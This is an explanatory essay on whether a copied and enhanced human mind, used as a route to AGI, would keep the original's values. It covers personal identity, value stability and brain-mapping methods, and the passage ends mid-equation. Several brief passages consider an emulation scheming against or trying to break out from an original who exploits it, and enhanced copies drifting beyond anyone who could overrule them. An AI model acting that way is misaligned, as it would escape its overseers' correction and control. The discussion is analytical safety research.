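# Would a copied and enhanced person keep their values?

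## What it means to build AGI from a copied person

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, including research and long-range planning. Most teams that hope to build one train a large neural network from scratch. A smaller body of writing, going back to the 1980s, considers starting with a particular person instead. Engineers would copy that person's mind onto a computer, run one or more copies, make the copies more intelligent, and let them build whatever comes next. Proponents hope that the powerful system at the end will still have the person's values. "Values" here means what somebody cares about for its own sake, as shown in their choices, judgements and reflection.

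"Copy" can mean two things. To make an emulation, engineers scan a brain and run a model of its neurons and connections on a computer. To make a behavioural copy, they train or prompt an AI system to act like the person, using a record of what the person has said and done. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, draws a similar distinction. An emulation matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal dynamics at some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model (a network that learns to predict text) trained on somebody's diary. The model may catch the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. A true emulation would find the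 memory or report that there is none. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues expect the model to fail mainly in situations unlike those in the diary, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it. This is a theoretical argument, not an experimental result, but it matters here because a very powerful version of a person would spend most of its time in situations that the person never met.

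As of 2026, researchers can run insect-scale brain simulations, such as the fly model that Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. They can also run language models that imitate particular people, with mixed success. Nobody has emulated a human brain, let alone enhanced an emulated person or seen one build a successor.

### Ana and the four steps

The proposal has four steps: copy, branch, enhance, and hand over to successors. An invented person, Ana, will serve as the example. She is forty-six and tests drinking water for a port city. Some years ago she published lead readings that her department wanted to withhold, and she lost a promotion for it. She would do almost anything for her teenage son, and she wants to live to see people swim in the river again. She eats meat but suspects that she shouldn't. Ana is the original, the living person who is copied.

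A laboratory first makes the copy. Moving a mind from brain to computer is usually called uploading, and Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes destructive uploading from uploading that leaves the original brain intact. Today's methods for mapping a brain's wiring in full only work on dead, preserved tissue, so Ana might not be alive when her emulation first runs. If no scan is possible, the laboratory can build a behavioural copy from her emails, notebooks and a few hundred hours of interviews. This is close to what Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading, in which engineers rebuild a mind from records.

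Then the laboratory starts more copies of Ana, called branches, which share a past up to the moment of copying and live separately afterwards. One works on water treatment while another reads machine learning papers, and within months they have different colleagues and worries. The operators can also save a branch and restore it later. In a 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman describe saving a person at peak productivity and rebooting from disk whenever that productivity fades. They add, half-jokingly, that Big Brother could use the same method to keep someone's goals from changing.

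Enhancement is any change that lets a copy solve problems the original could not. The simplest kind is running the copy faster, since this doesn't change how its brain is wired. At a thousand times normal speed, Ana lives through a year in under nine hours. Running more copies and giving them better tools also count as enhancement. Changing the mind itself counts too, but looks much riskier. Salamon and Shulman compare the brain to spaghetti code and warn that brains "can become inhuman fast" once somebody starts editing them.

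A successor is a later version that an earlier version makes or becomes. Ana's branches might rewrite themselves piece by piece until little of the scanned brain remains, or they might design a new system from scratch and put it in charge. Salamon and Shulman expect one of these unless research stops, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. They therefore call emulation an unstable state, and they keep the word AGI for what the emulations build. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses the word more loosely and counts a true human emulation as already a mostly aligned AGI "in a sense". The looser usage makes copying Ana sound like the last step, but in Salamon and Shulman's sense it only decides who will build the AGI.

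### From Moravec's operating room to alignment research

*Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) describes an early, concrete procedure for copying a person's brain into a computer. The patient lies awake with a numbed skull while a robot surgeon examines a clump of about a hundred neurons at the surface of the brain. The surgeon writes a program that models the clump's behaviour, runs it on a computer beside the bed and feeds it the same inputs that the neurons receive. Relays let the patient switch between the clump and the program by pressing a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and moves on to the next one. By the end, the computer has replaced the whole brain without interrupting the patient's thoughts.

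The button is clever because it gives the patient a check at every stage. But the check can only catch what somebody notices in the moments while the button is down, so it would miss a slow change in how the patient learns, or in what she comes to care about over a year.

Moravec offered the squeamish a single quick scan, or a portable computer, perhaps worn like glasses, that would watch and listen for years until it could anticipate its owner's every response and fool friends on the phone. When the owner died, this behavioural copy would move into a mechanical body and take over. Moravec described this decades before chatbots. Once transferred, the mind would run a thousand times faster, edit and extend its own program, and run in several machines at once. Moravec saw that the copies would diverge. He argued that deleting one of two copies at the instant of copying loses nobody, but that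 killing one after both have lived for a year is the murder of a unique human being.

His goal, however, was to help people keep up with superintelligent machines, not to preserve anyone's values. He expected people to swap skills and memories so freely that individuals would give way to "larger, communal egos". That should be uncomfortable for anyone who hopes Ana's values will shape where the process ends up.

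In a 2010 paper, excerpted as *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers suggested that people might upload their brains into computers and then enhance the result to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems. In a talk a year later, Salamon and Shulman treated the idea as a question about safety. MIRI (2014), the research institute where both had worked, later released the talk. People who work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users actually want, returned to the idea in 2025 and 2026. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, argued that copying a person may be close to the only way of solving alignment. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) is much less favorable to the idea, at least for the period when AGI first arrives, mainly because nobody is likely to emulate a human being before somebody else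 builds AGI by other means.

### Why start from a person

The designers of an AI system built from scratch have to give it values, and nobody knows how to write down the right ones. Salamon and Shulman compare the designers' task to threading a needle. They point out that values vary starkly even among animals, that the range of possible values seems far wider still, and that most ways of changing the world on a grand scale would kill us.

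Programmers who emulate Ana don't have to specify her values. They don't need to state that poisoned water is bad, or how bad it is compared with a lie, a lost job or a frightened city. If the scan is faithful, the emulation will contain whatever in Ana's brain led her to publish the lead readings, along with all the exceptions to her principles that she could never have listed.

Wyeth treats a copied person as what he calls an existence proof that near-perfect alignment between a weaker agent and a stronger one is possible. In principle, somebody could scan a human brain and run it faster. The result would be more capable than the original and, in some cases, would share the original's aims almost perfectly. Wyeth is confident of a weak version of this claim, that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original and want that person to survive. The strong version is that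 an emulation could act as a near-perfect agent of the original's wishes. He thinks this is true of only some people, and he expects the alignment to decay after a single upload as the emulation's mind drifts away from the original's.

The evidence for the argument is largely introspective. Wyeth reports that he would not exploit his own emulation and doesn't think that, as an emulation, he would scheme against his original. Plenty of people might sincerely say the same and be wrong. He also describes a bad case, in which the original forces the emulation to work constantly for no reward and the emulation tries to break out. If the laboratory rebooted Ana every morning, she might well feel the same way. The proof also covers only a mind that has been sped up, not one that has been edited, and Wyeth himself regards making emulations more rational, and keeping their values through self-improvement,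 as unsolved research problems.

Emulation also has practical attractions. Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, notes that psychology already tells us a lot about humans, so people could choose candidates carefully and design institutions for emulations in advance. Fast emulations could also monitor later, less humanlike systems. If one side in an arms race leads by four years and runs its emulations at a thousand times human speed, Salamon and Shulman calculate, it has four thousand years of thinking in which to work on safety. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about one such plan, describes the appeal as simply running alignment researchers faster rather than making them more productive. Salamon also reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer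 route to AGI, though this shows little more than what enthusiasts believed.

All of this depends heavily on the copy being faithful. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that engineers who can't measure some part of the brain will be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning, training the model until it works. A model that works is much easier to find than one that works the way a human does. The result could behave like a human over thirty seconds but grow steadily more alien as it learns.

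The advantage looks even smaller for a behavioural copy, because its values are inferred from a person's words and actions, much as any AI system trained on human writing picks up values. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2026) proposes a language model that imitates one user's personality, values and preferences, and keeps asking the user when it is unsure. He claims only that this "weakly" solves the problem of an agent whose interests differ from its employer's, and says that it cannot solve the larger alignment problem. He also finds that current chatbots imitate him badly, even though they could draw on a large amount of his writing.

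### Three questions that people run together

Andregg, whose company Eon Systems wants to upload people, promises that a successful upload would feel like you and, most importantly, be aligned with your values. Moravec called a faithful copy "exactly as good as the original". Both statements blur three questions that can have different answers: whether the copy is the same person, whether it has the same values, and whether those values are good for everyone else.

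The first question is whether the copy is the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has all his qualities. If somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload is likewise a different person from the original. Even if Ana's emulation is somebody else, she would still refuse to hide the lead readings, so the people who drink the water would be no worse off, although Ana herself may have died.

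A person can also stay the same person while their values change. A commenter on Wyeth's post says that he had different values ten years ago, and that a much faster copy of him would quickly diverge from him. Wyeth answers that people usually endorse the ways their values change. This doesn't impress the commenter, who says people naturally approve of the change because they already hold the new values.

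Philosophers call a value indexical when it refers to the person who holds it. Ana, for example, wants to see her son grown up. In a perfect copy of that wish, "I" refers to the emulation, so Ana and the emulation each want to be there as his mother. They conflict because the copy is accurate. Wyeth thinks that an upload has to "re-center" such values on itself, and that this can fail when a person's values are highly indexical.

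Copying a person's values perfectly doesn't make those values good for others. Another commenter describes a charming, almost completely amoral chief executive and observes that a flawless upload of him would still be a dangerous intelligence. The same goes for otherwise decent people who badly want to control how others live. Wyeth replies that he would emulate a relatively large number of people, more than ten and eventually perhaps everyone, and let the majority enforce norms against the bad ones, as societies do now. That could work, but it relies on a balance of power, which depends on who gets copied first and how fast the copies run. Wyeth doesn't believe in shared "human values" and argues only for aligning one system with one person. Even Ana is a doubtful case. A city that trusts her with its water might not want her to think a thousand times faster than anyone who could overrule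 her, especially when her son was in trouble.

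## Deciding whether the person, the values or both must survive

Before anyone scans Ana, she and the laboratory have to agree on what would count as success. Ana may care most about waking up inside the computer. The people who drink the water she tests need whoever wakes up to care about it as she does. Philosophers have written far more about whether a person would survive copying than about whether her values would, so we begin with survival.

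### When one person becomes two

Much of the writing on copied people goes back to a case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Chalmers describes his discussion of uploading as largely an extension of Parfit's. People can live with only one working hemisphere of the brain. Suppose, going beyond what biology allows, that either of Ana's hemispheres could carry her memories and character by itself. Her body is failing, so surgeons move the left hemisphere into a healthy body and lose the right one. The woman who wakes up remembers the lead readings and asks after her son. Most people would say that Ana survived, and would say the same if the surgeons had saved only the right hemisphere.

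Now the surgeons save both and put each into a different body. Two women, Lena and Rita, wake up remembering Ana's life. They can't both be Ana, because then Lena would be Rita, and one can catch a cold while the other stays well. There is also no reason to say that only one of them is Ana, since neither has a better claim. That leaves the answer that Ana no longer exists. Yet either transplant alone would have saved her, and the only difference here is that both worked.

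Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters. Ana's memories, intentions and character carry on in both women through overlapping psychological links, a connection he calls relation R. Unlike identity, relation R can hold between Ana and two different people. If relation R is what Ana has reason to care about, she should consider the double operation about as good as surviving, although strictly speaking neither woman is her.

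The conclusion depends on there being no deeper fact about which woman is Ana. Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics* that science might one day find one. Before anyone knew about DNA, a careful thinker could have argued that being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. Geneticists then found a further fact, the biological link, which many people and legal systems now treat as important. Kent raises the possibility that a future theory of consciousness could likewise imply that a person can have only one successor, or that no emulation on an ordinary computer continues the person it came from. But his analogy also supports Parfit a little, because people still disagree, as Kent says, about whether the biological link is what makes somebody a parent. A new fact about identity might leave Ana just as unsure about what to care about.

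### Would the upload be Ana?

Chalmers gives one argument that destructive uploading kills the person and another that it doesn't. The pessimistic argument starts with a case in which the laboratory scans Ana without harming her and starts the emulation the next day. It seems natural to say that the woman who drove home to her son is still Ana and that the emulation is somebody new. But if the emulation isn't Ana while she is alive, it's hard to see why destroying her brain would turn it into Ana. On this argument, destructive uploading leaves Ana dead and somebody else running.

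An optimist could adopt the closest-continuer theory, which says that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. The emulation would then be Ana only if the original had died, so whether Ana survives as the emulation could depend on whether a technician switched off a machine in another room. Chalmers thinks the optimist does better to treat the case as fission. Ana then survives, in Parfit's sense, as both the woman driving home and the emulation, though this leaves open which of them owns her house.

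In the optimistic argument, engineers replace one per cent of Ana's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. She stays awake and notices nothing. It's very hard to pick a month in which she dies, so after a hundred months she seems to have survived with no biological brain. The engineers could also make the same replacements over hours, then minutes, then seconds. If none of these speeds kills her, it isn't obvious why replacing everything at once would.

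According to Chalmers, the pessimist's best reply is that the person survives because of the intermediate stages. People similarly say that a ship remains the same ship if its owners replace it plank by plank, but that a replica built from scratch is a new one. The pessimist could also say that Ana dies a little with each replacement, but then the normal turnover of matter in everyone's brain might be killing us too.

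Chalmers leans towards optimism about surviving an upload. He would hesitate before a destructive upload but happily accept a gradual one. Ana doesn't have the gradual option, because nobody knows how to replace a living brain neuron by neuron. Other philosophers are divided about survival. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive a teleporter that rebuilds them from new matter, and 31% said that it kills them. Among those who favoured a psychological theory of identity, 67% chose survival and 22% chose death. Among those who favoured a biological theory, 12% chose survival and 70% chose death. Confidence in survival might well be lower for uploading, which the survey didn't ask about, because uploading also replaces the brain with a computer.

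### Ana as a play with many printings

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, tries to give each side part of what it wants by distinguishing types from tokens. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives because it is a type, and any good copy is a token of it. Walker suggests that people are like this too. On this view, if a laboratory destroys Ana's brain and starts a thousand emulations of her, one token of Ana is gone, but the type survives in the thousand new ones.

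This accounts for some reactions that otherwise seem inconsistent. Walker informally asked students and friends whether they would use a teleporter to Mars to avoid three weeks in a spaceship, and most said they wouldn't. He also asked people to imagine that a stroke tonight will ruin much of their memory and intelligence, and that aliens can make a healthy replica but will let only one of the two bodies live. Most preferred that the replica live. Walker thinks losing the token is a real loss, but sometimes worth accepting.

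A defender of the body could answer that people choose the replica for their family's sake, or because they want somebody to finish their work. Walker tells his respondents to choose selfishly, but nobody can be sure that they manage it. The comparison to a play also has a problem. *Hamlet* is finished, so two good copies stay the same for centuries, whereas two emulations of Ana will differ within hours. Walker sets this aside because it doesn't matter at the moment of copying. That is reasonable for his purpose, but the laboratory plans to run Ana for years. If it still wants to call the emulations the same type after a year, it has to say which of Ana's features define the type. Her values would surely be among them, so the laboratory couldn't use the type's survival as evidence that her values survived.

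Walker adds a practical reason for treating copies as the same person. If the law treated every copy as somebody new, a man could commit murder, step into a machine that destroys him and makes a replica, and walk out legally innocent. Walker thinks the law should hold the replica responsible. This is a good reason for letting debts and guilt pass to a copy, but it doesn't show whether Ana herself will wake up.

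### Whether Ana survives becoming smarter

The laboratory plans to enhance the copy. In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an excerpt from a 2019 book, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that enhancement can end a person's life without their knowing it. She mainly argues against patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of computation and survives wherever the pattern continues. In her example, from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour that could kill him at any moment, so he pays a company to move his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still lying in the machine with his tumour. The android and the man in the machine have the same pattern, so patternism implies that both are Jake, but only one person can really be Jake.

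Schneider considers adding a requirement of continuity through space and time. Jake's body follows an unbroken path from his birth to the scanner and out again, while the android starts somewhere else. Under this requirement, the man with the tumour is Jake, the android is a replacement, and no ordinary upload would count as survival. If a person's pattern is also essential to them, changing it too much would end the person even if the changes were made within their own brain.

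Parfit's followers can accept everything Schneider says about Jake and deny that it matters as much as she thinks. She has shown that two beings with the same pattern aren't one person, but Jake may still have reason to care about the android as he does about his own future. As for enhancement, Chalmers thinks a person could survive a complete overhaul if engineers changed one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. That is plausible for small steps, but enough of them might leave nothing Ana would recognise.

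Schneider also describes people who think there is no self to preserve. They might still want to enhance themselves because they value greater intelligence or higher forms of consciousness and hope that a "successor" will have these qualities. They wouldn't care whether the successor is them.

### The same person with other values

So even on Schneider's strict view of survival, Ana's values can outlast her. She could also survive without keeping them. For example, she could live to eighty in one body, on one unbroken path through space and time, and gradually stop caring about anyone outside her family. Neither Schneider's continuity requirement nor gradual uploading would prevent that. A brain injury or a drug can sometimes cause such a change faster.

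On a psychological theory, a person's survival depends partly on their values, which help link them to their later self. Losing all of those values overnight would therefore weaken relation R. But the theory mainly requires overlapping links, and slow change leaves plenty of those. Ana at forty-six resembles Ana at fifty, who resembles Ana at fifty-four, and this can continue until she becomes someone her forty-six-year-old self might dislike.

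Ordinary speech blurs the difference between losing the person and losing their values. People say that somebody "isn't the same person" after a religious conversion or a bad divorce. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Strohminger and Nichols asked people to judge how much imagined changes would alter who somebody is, and found that changes to moral traits counted for more than changes to memory or perception. This explains why a promise that an upload will still be "you" sounds like a promise about values. But the study is about how people judge identity, so it can't settle whether a cruel Ana would be a new person or the same person behaving badly.

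In building AGI, the laboratory could get what the city needs without preserving Ana herself, but not without preserving her values. Ana is entitled to care about both, since she is the one who might die.

### Three standards for keeping values

"The copy has Ana's values" can mean at least three things. The most direct is that Ana and the copy would now make the same judgments and choices if they were in the same situation and had the same facts.

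A second meaning is that Ana and the copy would reach the same judgements if they had equal time to learn, argue and think, whatever either believes today.

The remaining standard is endorsement, which requires the original to approve of any changes in the copy's values. Whether she approves beforehand or afterwards matters a lot.

Suppose the scan preserves all Ana's current opinions, including her suspicion that she shouldn't eat meat, but misses whatever in her brain would make her give up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse. At first, the copy answers every question as she would. Ten years later, both have visited a slaughterhouse, and Ana is a vegetarian but the copy still eats ham. The copy kept the opinions Ana held when she was scanned, but not the way she would revise them on reflection.

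| What happens to the copy | Same verdicts now | Same verdicts after reflection | Ana approves beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan misses what would have made Ana give up meat | Yes | No | No |
| The copy gives up meat after a week of thought, as Ana would have done in ten years | No | Yes | Probably |
| The copy decides that Ana's son matters no more than any other child, as Ana herself would have decided after long reflection | No | Yes | No |
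| Tired of the trouble that it caused her, Ana asks for a copy that is less stubborn about publishing bad results | No | No | Yes |

The case of the son is the most troubling because the copy has followed Ana's values to where they lead if reflection is the standard, but has betrayed her about what she cares about most if the standard is her approval. The last row should worry anyone who thinks the person's consent is enough, because Ana could agree to lose the trait that made her worth copying.

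Ana's present verdicts are the easiest to compare, and a copy that disagrees with them without a good explanation is probably a bad copy. But this standard only covers matters on which Ana has a view. She has no view on how to govern ten thousand emulated people, and a very powerful copy would face such questions all the time. The reflection and endorsement standards are attempts to work out what her values imply about questions she hasn't decided.

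### What "I" means in a copy

Two people can give the same verdict and still disagree when it rests on an indexical value, one that refers to its holder. If someone asked Ana and the emulation who should own Ana's house, both would answer "me", but they would mean different people.

Not everything Ana wants is like this. If she wants people to swim in the river for the swimmers' sake, the wish can be copied unchanged, since it contains no "I". Her love for her son is for a particular boy, and the emulation can love the same boy. But her wish to live long enough to see the swimmers is indexical, meaning that it depends on who "I" is, so somebody has to decide what happens to it in the copy.

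One option is to let "I" in the emulation's values keep referring to the original. The emulation would then want the biological Ana to live to see the river and wouldn't care much about its own survival. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth calls this alignment "centered on the original" and thinks that some people are sentimental enough to serve their originals under almost any conditions. Most people's emulations would need a deliberate change to the mind to do this, and an emulation that doesn't care whether somebody deletes it lacks a large part of Ana.

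Or the "I" in Ana's wish can come to refer to the copy, as it does if nobody interferes. Ana could also widen the wish to cover anyone who continues her. Wyeth says that he already cares about future versions of himself roughly equally, whatever they run on, and expects this to remain almost as true after a split. If he is right about himself, copying raises less of a problem for him than for most people. A commenter on his post points out that somebody who wants to be powerful *personally* would get no satisfaction from a powerful copy.

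Wyeth suspects that indexical values are fundamental to any limited mind. He thinks such a mind needs a picture of the world that includes itself, because it can't model the whole world and has to notice its own mistakes. Its values then grow out of that picture. For example, Wyeth wants to do mathematics himself for the next ten thousand years, not just have somebody do it. This is a conjecture, but it fits Ana well enough. The exception is a completely selfless altruist, whose values would hardly need re-aiming. A like-minded friend might serve that altruist about as well as a copy would. Wyeth accepts that this may be a counterexample to his view that people need emulations of themselves, though he doubts that two altruists ever agree exactly.

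### How much people change anyway

It would be unfair to demand that an emulation stay more constant than a living person, or at least the laboratory should know when it is demanding this. Wyeth's post led to a long argument about how constant people are. The commenter who distrusted people's approval of their own changes estimated that this approval is roughly 70% tautology, 20% after-the-fact justification and only 10% real agreement from the earlier self. He suggested that Wyeth at four or five would have wanted his adult self to spend far more money on sweets and toys. Wyeth replied that he had wanted to play with swords at that age and still does. He added that children may not be complete agents, and that minds become much more stable once they mature.

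The percentages are invented, but researchers can check the claim about maturity by asking the same adults about their values over many years. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. Their questionnaire measured nine broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence (caring for the people around one). They correlated the order in which each person ranked these values in 2008 with the order in 2020, so that 1 means the order is unchanged and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was .61 and the median .70. A quarter of the people scored below .47, and another quarter above .84. Millennials, the youngest group, averaged .48, and baby boomers averaged .64.

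These numbers probably make people look less steady than they are. Leijen and colleagues also calculated how well people kept their positions relative to one another on each value. The correlation averaged .44 over twelve years, but it was already only .53 between the first two waves, a year apart. Few people overhaul their values in a year, so much of the apparent change is likely to be mood or imprecise measurement. If all of the first year's change were noise, a rough correction would divide .44 by .53 and put the twelve-year figure at about .83. That estimate is too high, since some of the first year's change must have been real.

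The lasting change was mostly among the young. Millennials came to care more about security and self-direction (choosing one's own goals) and less about power and stimulation, while the oldest generation didn't change in any consistent direction. In Germany, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* that adults' values keep developing, though more slowly than earlier in life. They studied 1,209 highly educated peace activists and a sample representative of the German population. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* gives the periods as 1999 to 2017 for the activists and 1990 to 2016 for the general sample. It identifies only the German and Dutch projects as having followed adults' values over a substantial part of the lifespan, so there is little evidence for predicting how anyone's values would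 change over a century.

Comparing young and old people at one time is quicker but can mislead. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* compared people aged 18 to 75 and found that older people put more weight on conservation (tradition, conformity and security) and less on openness to change, and that hedonism declined steadily with age. Leijen and colleagues found that Millennials value hedonism more than other generations do, but that adults' hedonism stays stable over time. So at least part of the decline probably reflects when people were born, and an emulation of a thirty-year-old who values pleasure may not come to value it less.

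An emulation running at a thousand times normal speed would live through twelve years in less than four and a half days. Nobody knows whether the values of Ana's emulation would drift as far in that time as a Dutch adult's do in twelve years. Leijen and colleagues list common explanations for value change in adults: upheavals such as wars and economic crises, physical decline, and life events such as becoming a parent or retiring. An emulation might never grow old and might spend its twelve years reading technical papers in an empty room. Its values could change much less than a living person's, or much more. The questionnaires are also too coarse to answer the city's question. Ana could rank benevolence first on both questionnaires even if she had decided in between that hiding a few lead readings was kind.

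Endorsement is harder still when people don't foresee the change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson found that people of all ages reported that their values, personality and tastes had changed a good deal over the past ten years, but expected them to change much less over the next ten. Some of the gap could come from people misremembering how different they used to be. Still, if Ana signs a form approving "the sort of changes I'd normally go through", she probably has too small a change in mind.

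### Whether reflection has one end point

Reflection looks like the best of the three standards, since it lets a copy learn but still limits what it can become. But using it means assuming that Ana's reflection would lead to a particular set of values. Many philosophers assume something similar about value in general. According to idealizing subjectivism, what is valuable for Ana is whatever she would value after ideal reflection, with full information and clear thinking. Her present opinions can then be mistaken even if there are no moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes.

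The first problem is the word "ideal". Ana has love for her son, loyalty to her neighbours, stubbornness, guilt about ham and a dozen other motives that conflict with each other. If she had a neat list of goals instead, she would only need reflection to work out how to achieve them. More information will correct her factual mistakes, but it can't settle how much her son's future is worth compared with clean water for a stranger's child.

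The order of events may matter too. Suppose one version of Ana spends a month at her son's hospital bed and then reads philosophers who say we should care about everyone equally, while another version reads them first. Both eventually have the same experiences and read the same books, but they could still end up with different priorities, and each could give sensible reasons for hers.

Ana could try to settle this by choosing the process herself, but she may be torn about that too. She trusts calm reflection, yet she also thinks that being calm about poisoned children is a fault. Asking which process she would choose after reflecting raises the same problem, because someone still has to decide how she reflects on that choice. Her approval afterwards wouldn't help much either, because almost any process that changes people's values enough can get them to approve of it. A retreat that dissolved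 her attachment to her family might leave her serene and grateful for it, and so might brainwashing.

Reflection can still help. Perhaps most reasonable processes bring Ana to roughly the same conclusions. Even if they don't, their results may have a lot in common, and it's hard to imagine any process that ends with her wanting lead in the water. She could also go in small steps and let each slightly wiser Ana decide how to take the next one. Most people would probably want to do it this way. It works best near the start, when the improvements are things like more sleep and better information, and gets harder to trust once the later Anas have reasons that the first one can't follow.

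A discussion in the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* shows why this matters when deciding whether to copy a person at all. A commenter asked Wyeth whether there is a correct way to turn fuzzy human preferences into precise ones, noting that even "I don't want to die" is fuzzy. It doesn't specify, for example, whether Ana would be satisfied if an AI kept her alive in a comfortable zoo. If there is a correct way to make her preferences precise, an AI that isn't an emulation could in principle find it. An emulation of Ana might even be worse at finding it, because she may lack the patience or the talent for philosophy. If there is no correct way, the only way to find out what Ana would decide is to let her, or a copy of her, decide.

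Wyeth thinks there is no correct completion to look up. He says a person's values may be about as complex as their whole mind, so working them out exactly more or less requires running the mind. But he denies that his plan depends on this, because if a correct completion does exist, some of the emulated people can find it or build an AGI that does. His opponent replies that it's risky to rest a safety plan on philosophical questions that nobody is likely to settle in time, and would rather pause AI for decades while people make progress on them.

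Wyeth also concedes that he isn't sure one person's values always settle into a single equilibrium, and he guesses that the result depends on their surroundings. This makes his position harder to defend, because the laboratory chooses an emulation's surroundings, including its colleagues, books, workload and speed. If those determine which version of Ana emerges, then running her mind gives only one possible answer to what she values, and the operators have helped to determine that answer.

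A reasonable version of the standard would require the copy to end up with values that Ana herself might have reached, under conditions she would accept. She can set some of those conditions before the scan, while there is only one of her, such as who may argue with the copy, how fast it may run, and when it must stop and ask. She can also rule out some outcomes in advance. If she forbids any reflection that ends with her son counting for no more than a stranger, she may be protecting a mistake, but it is hard to say who else should have the right to correct it.

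## Copying a person by scanning the brain

Suppose Ana has settled her conditions and agreed to a scan. The laboratory now has to preserve her brain, image it, trace the wiring, work out how each neuron behaves, add the rules by which connections change, and supply a body or a substitute for one. Nobody has taken any animal through all six steps. Each step could lose part of what Ana cares about, and some losses wouldn't show for months.

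### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Some of the work has to happen while Ana is alive, because dead tissue shows which neurons connect but not how they behave. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also want recordings of living brains, to set a model's parameters and to check it afterwards. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in clinical settings and only in tiny volumes, so Ana's own recordings would cover very little of her brain.

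After her death, technicians fix her brain tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place. All electrical activity stops, and whatever she was thinking is lost. This probably matters little for her values, because patients whose brains show no electrical activity during deep-cooling surgery usually wake up with their memories and characters intact. A long delay before fixation would be worse, because the brain's structure starts to decay.

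The technicians then cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. The images show the shapes of individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, but hardly any of their chemistry. Two synapses that look alike can have different receptors, the proteins that pick up a chemical signal, so one may respond strongly to dopamine and the other not at all. Dopamine helps a brain learn what is worth pursuing, so what Ana finds rewarding may depend partly on differences that the images don't show.

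Expansion microscopy helps with this. Technicians swell the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses. They can then stain proteins of their choice, but they have to know which ones to choose. Schons, who led the 2025 report, warns in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that an accurate model of a neuron's activity might need hundreds of molecular labels. If the laboratory learns this after it has used up Ana's brain, it can't go back and add the missing labels.

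Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, mostly places where it has split one neuron into several or merged several into one. Scattered mistakes would probably act like a little noise. Consistently losing one kind of fibre, such as the thin, widely branching ones that release dopamine and serotonin, would be worse because it would weaken one system throughout the brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, proofreaders had finished 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that piece.

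### Working out what each neuron does

A complete wiring diagram would not provide most of the numbers needed to model a brain. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells they join (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

Recording every neuron's activity would fill in many of these numbers, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300. According to Schons, the best recordings capture half of them in a worm that can't move and less than a third in one that can, partly because a crawling worm swings its head too fast for the tracking software. Researchers published the worm's first wiring diagram in 1986 and have completed about ten since. Simulated worms now reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body, but even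 the most advanced still can't learn. Experiments on living worms also show that wiring alone is a poor predictor of how activity spreads, apparently because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

Recording a whole human brain neuron by neuron will probably remain infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest learning how structure relates to behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying the results to bigger brains. Schons expects researchers to pool data from many individuals, so the first emulations would be generic and wouldn't preserve anyone's personality. Generic emulations are fine for neuroscience, but in Ana's case the laboratory will fill any gaps in her data with typical numbers. If her stubbornness about the lead readings depends on something unusual in her, this averaging could remove it and make the copy slightly more agreeable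 than she is.

In 2024, Schons reports, researchers at Fudan University ran a human-sized simulation of 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of biological time. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show single cells, and each simulated neuron had a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one. The simulation shows that computers can handle a model of that size, but it provides no evidence about whether the researcher could be copied.

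### One constant for a whole fly brain

The fruit fly offers the best evidence of how far wiring can go by itself. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from a map of an adult fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They treated every neuron as identical. Each one follows the same equation:

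$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}$$

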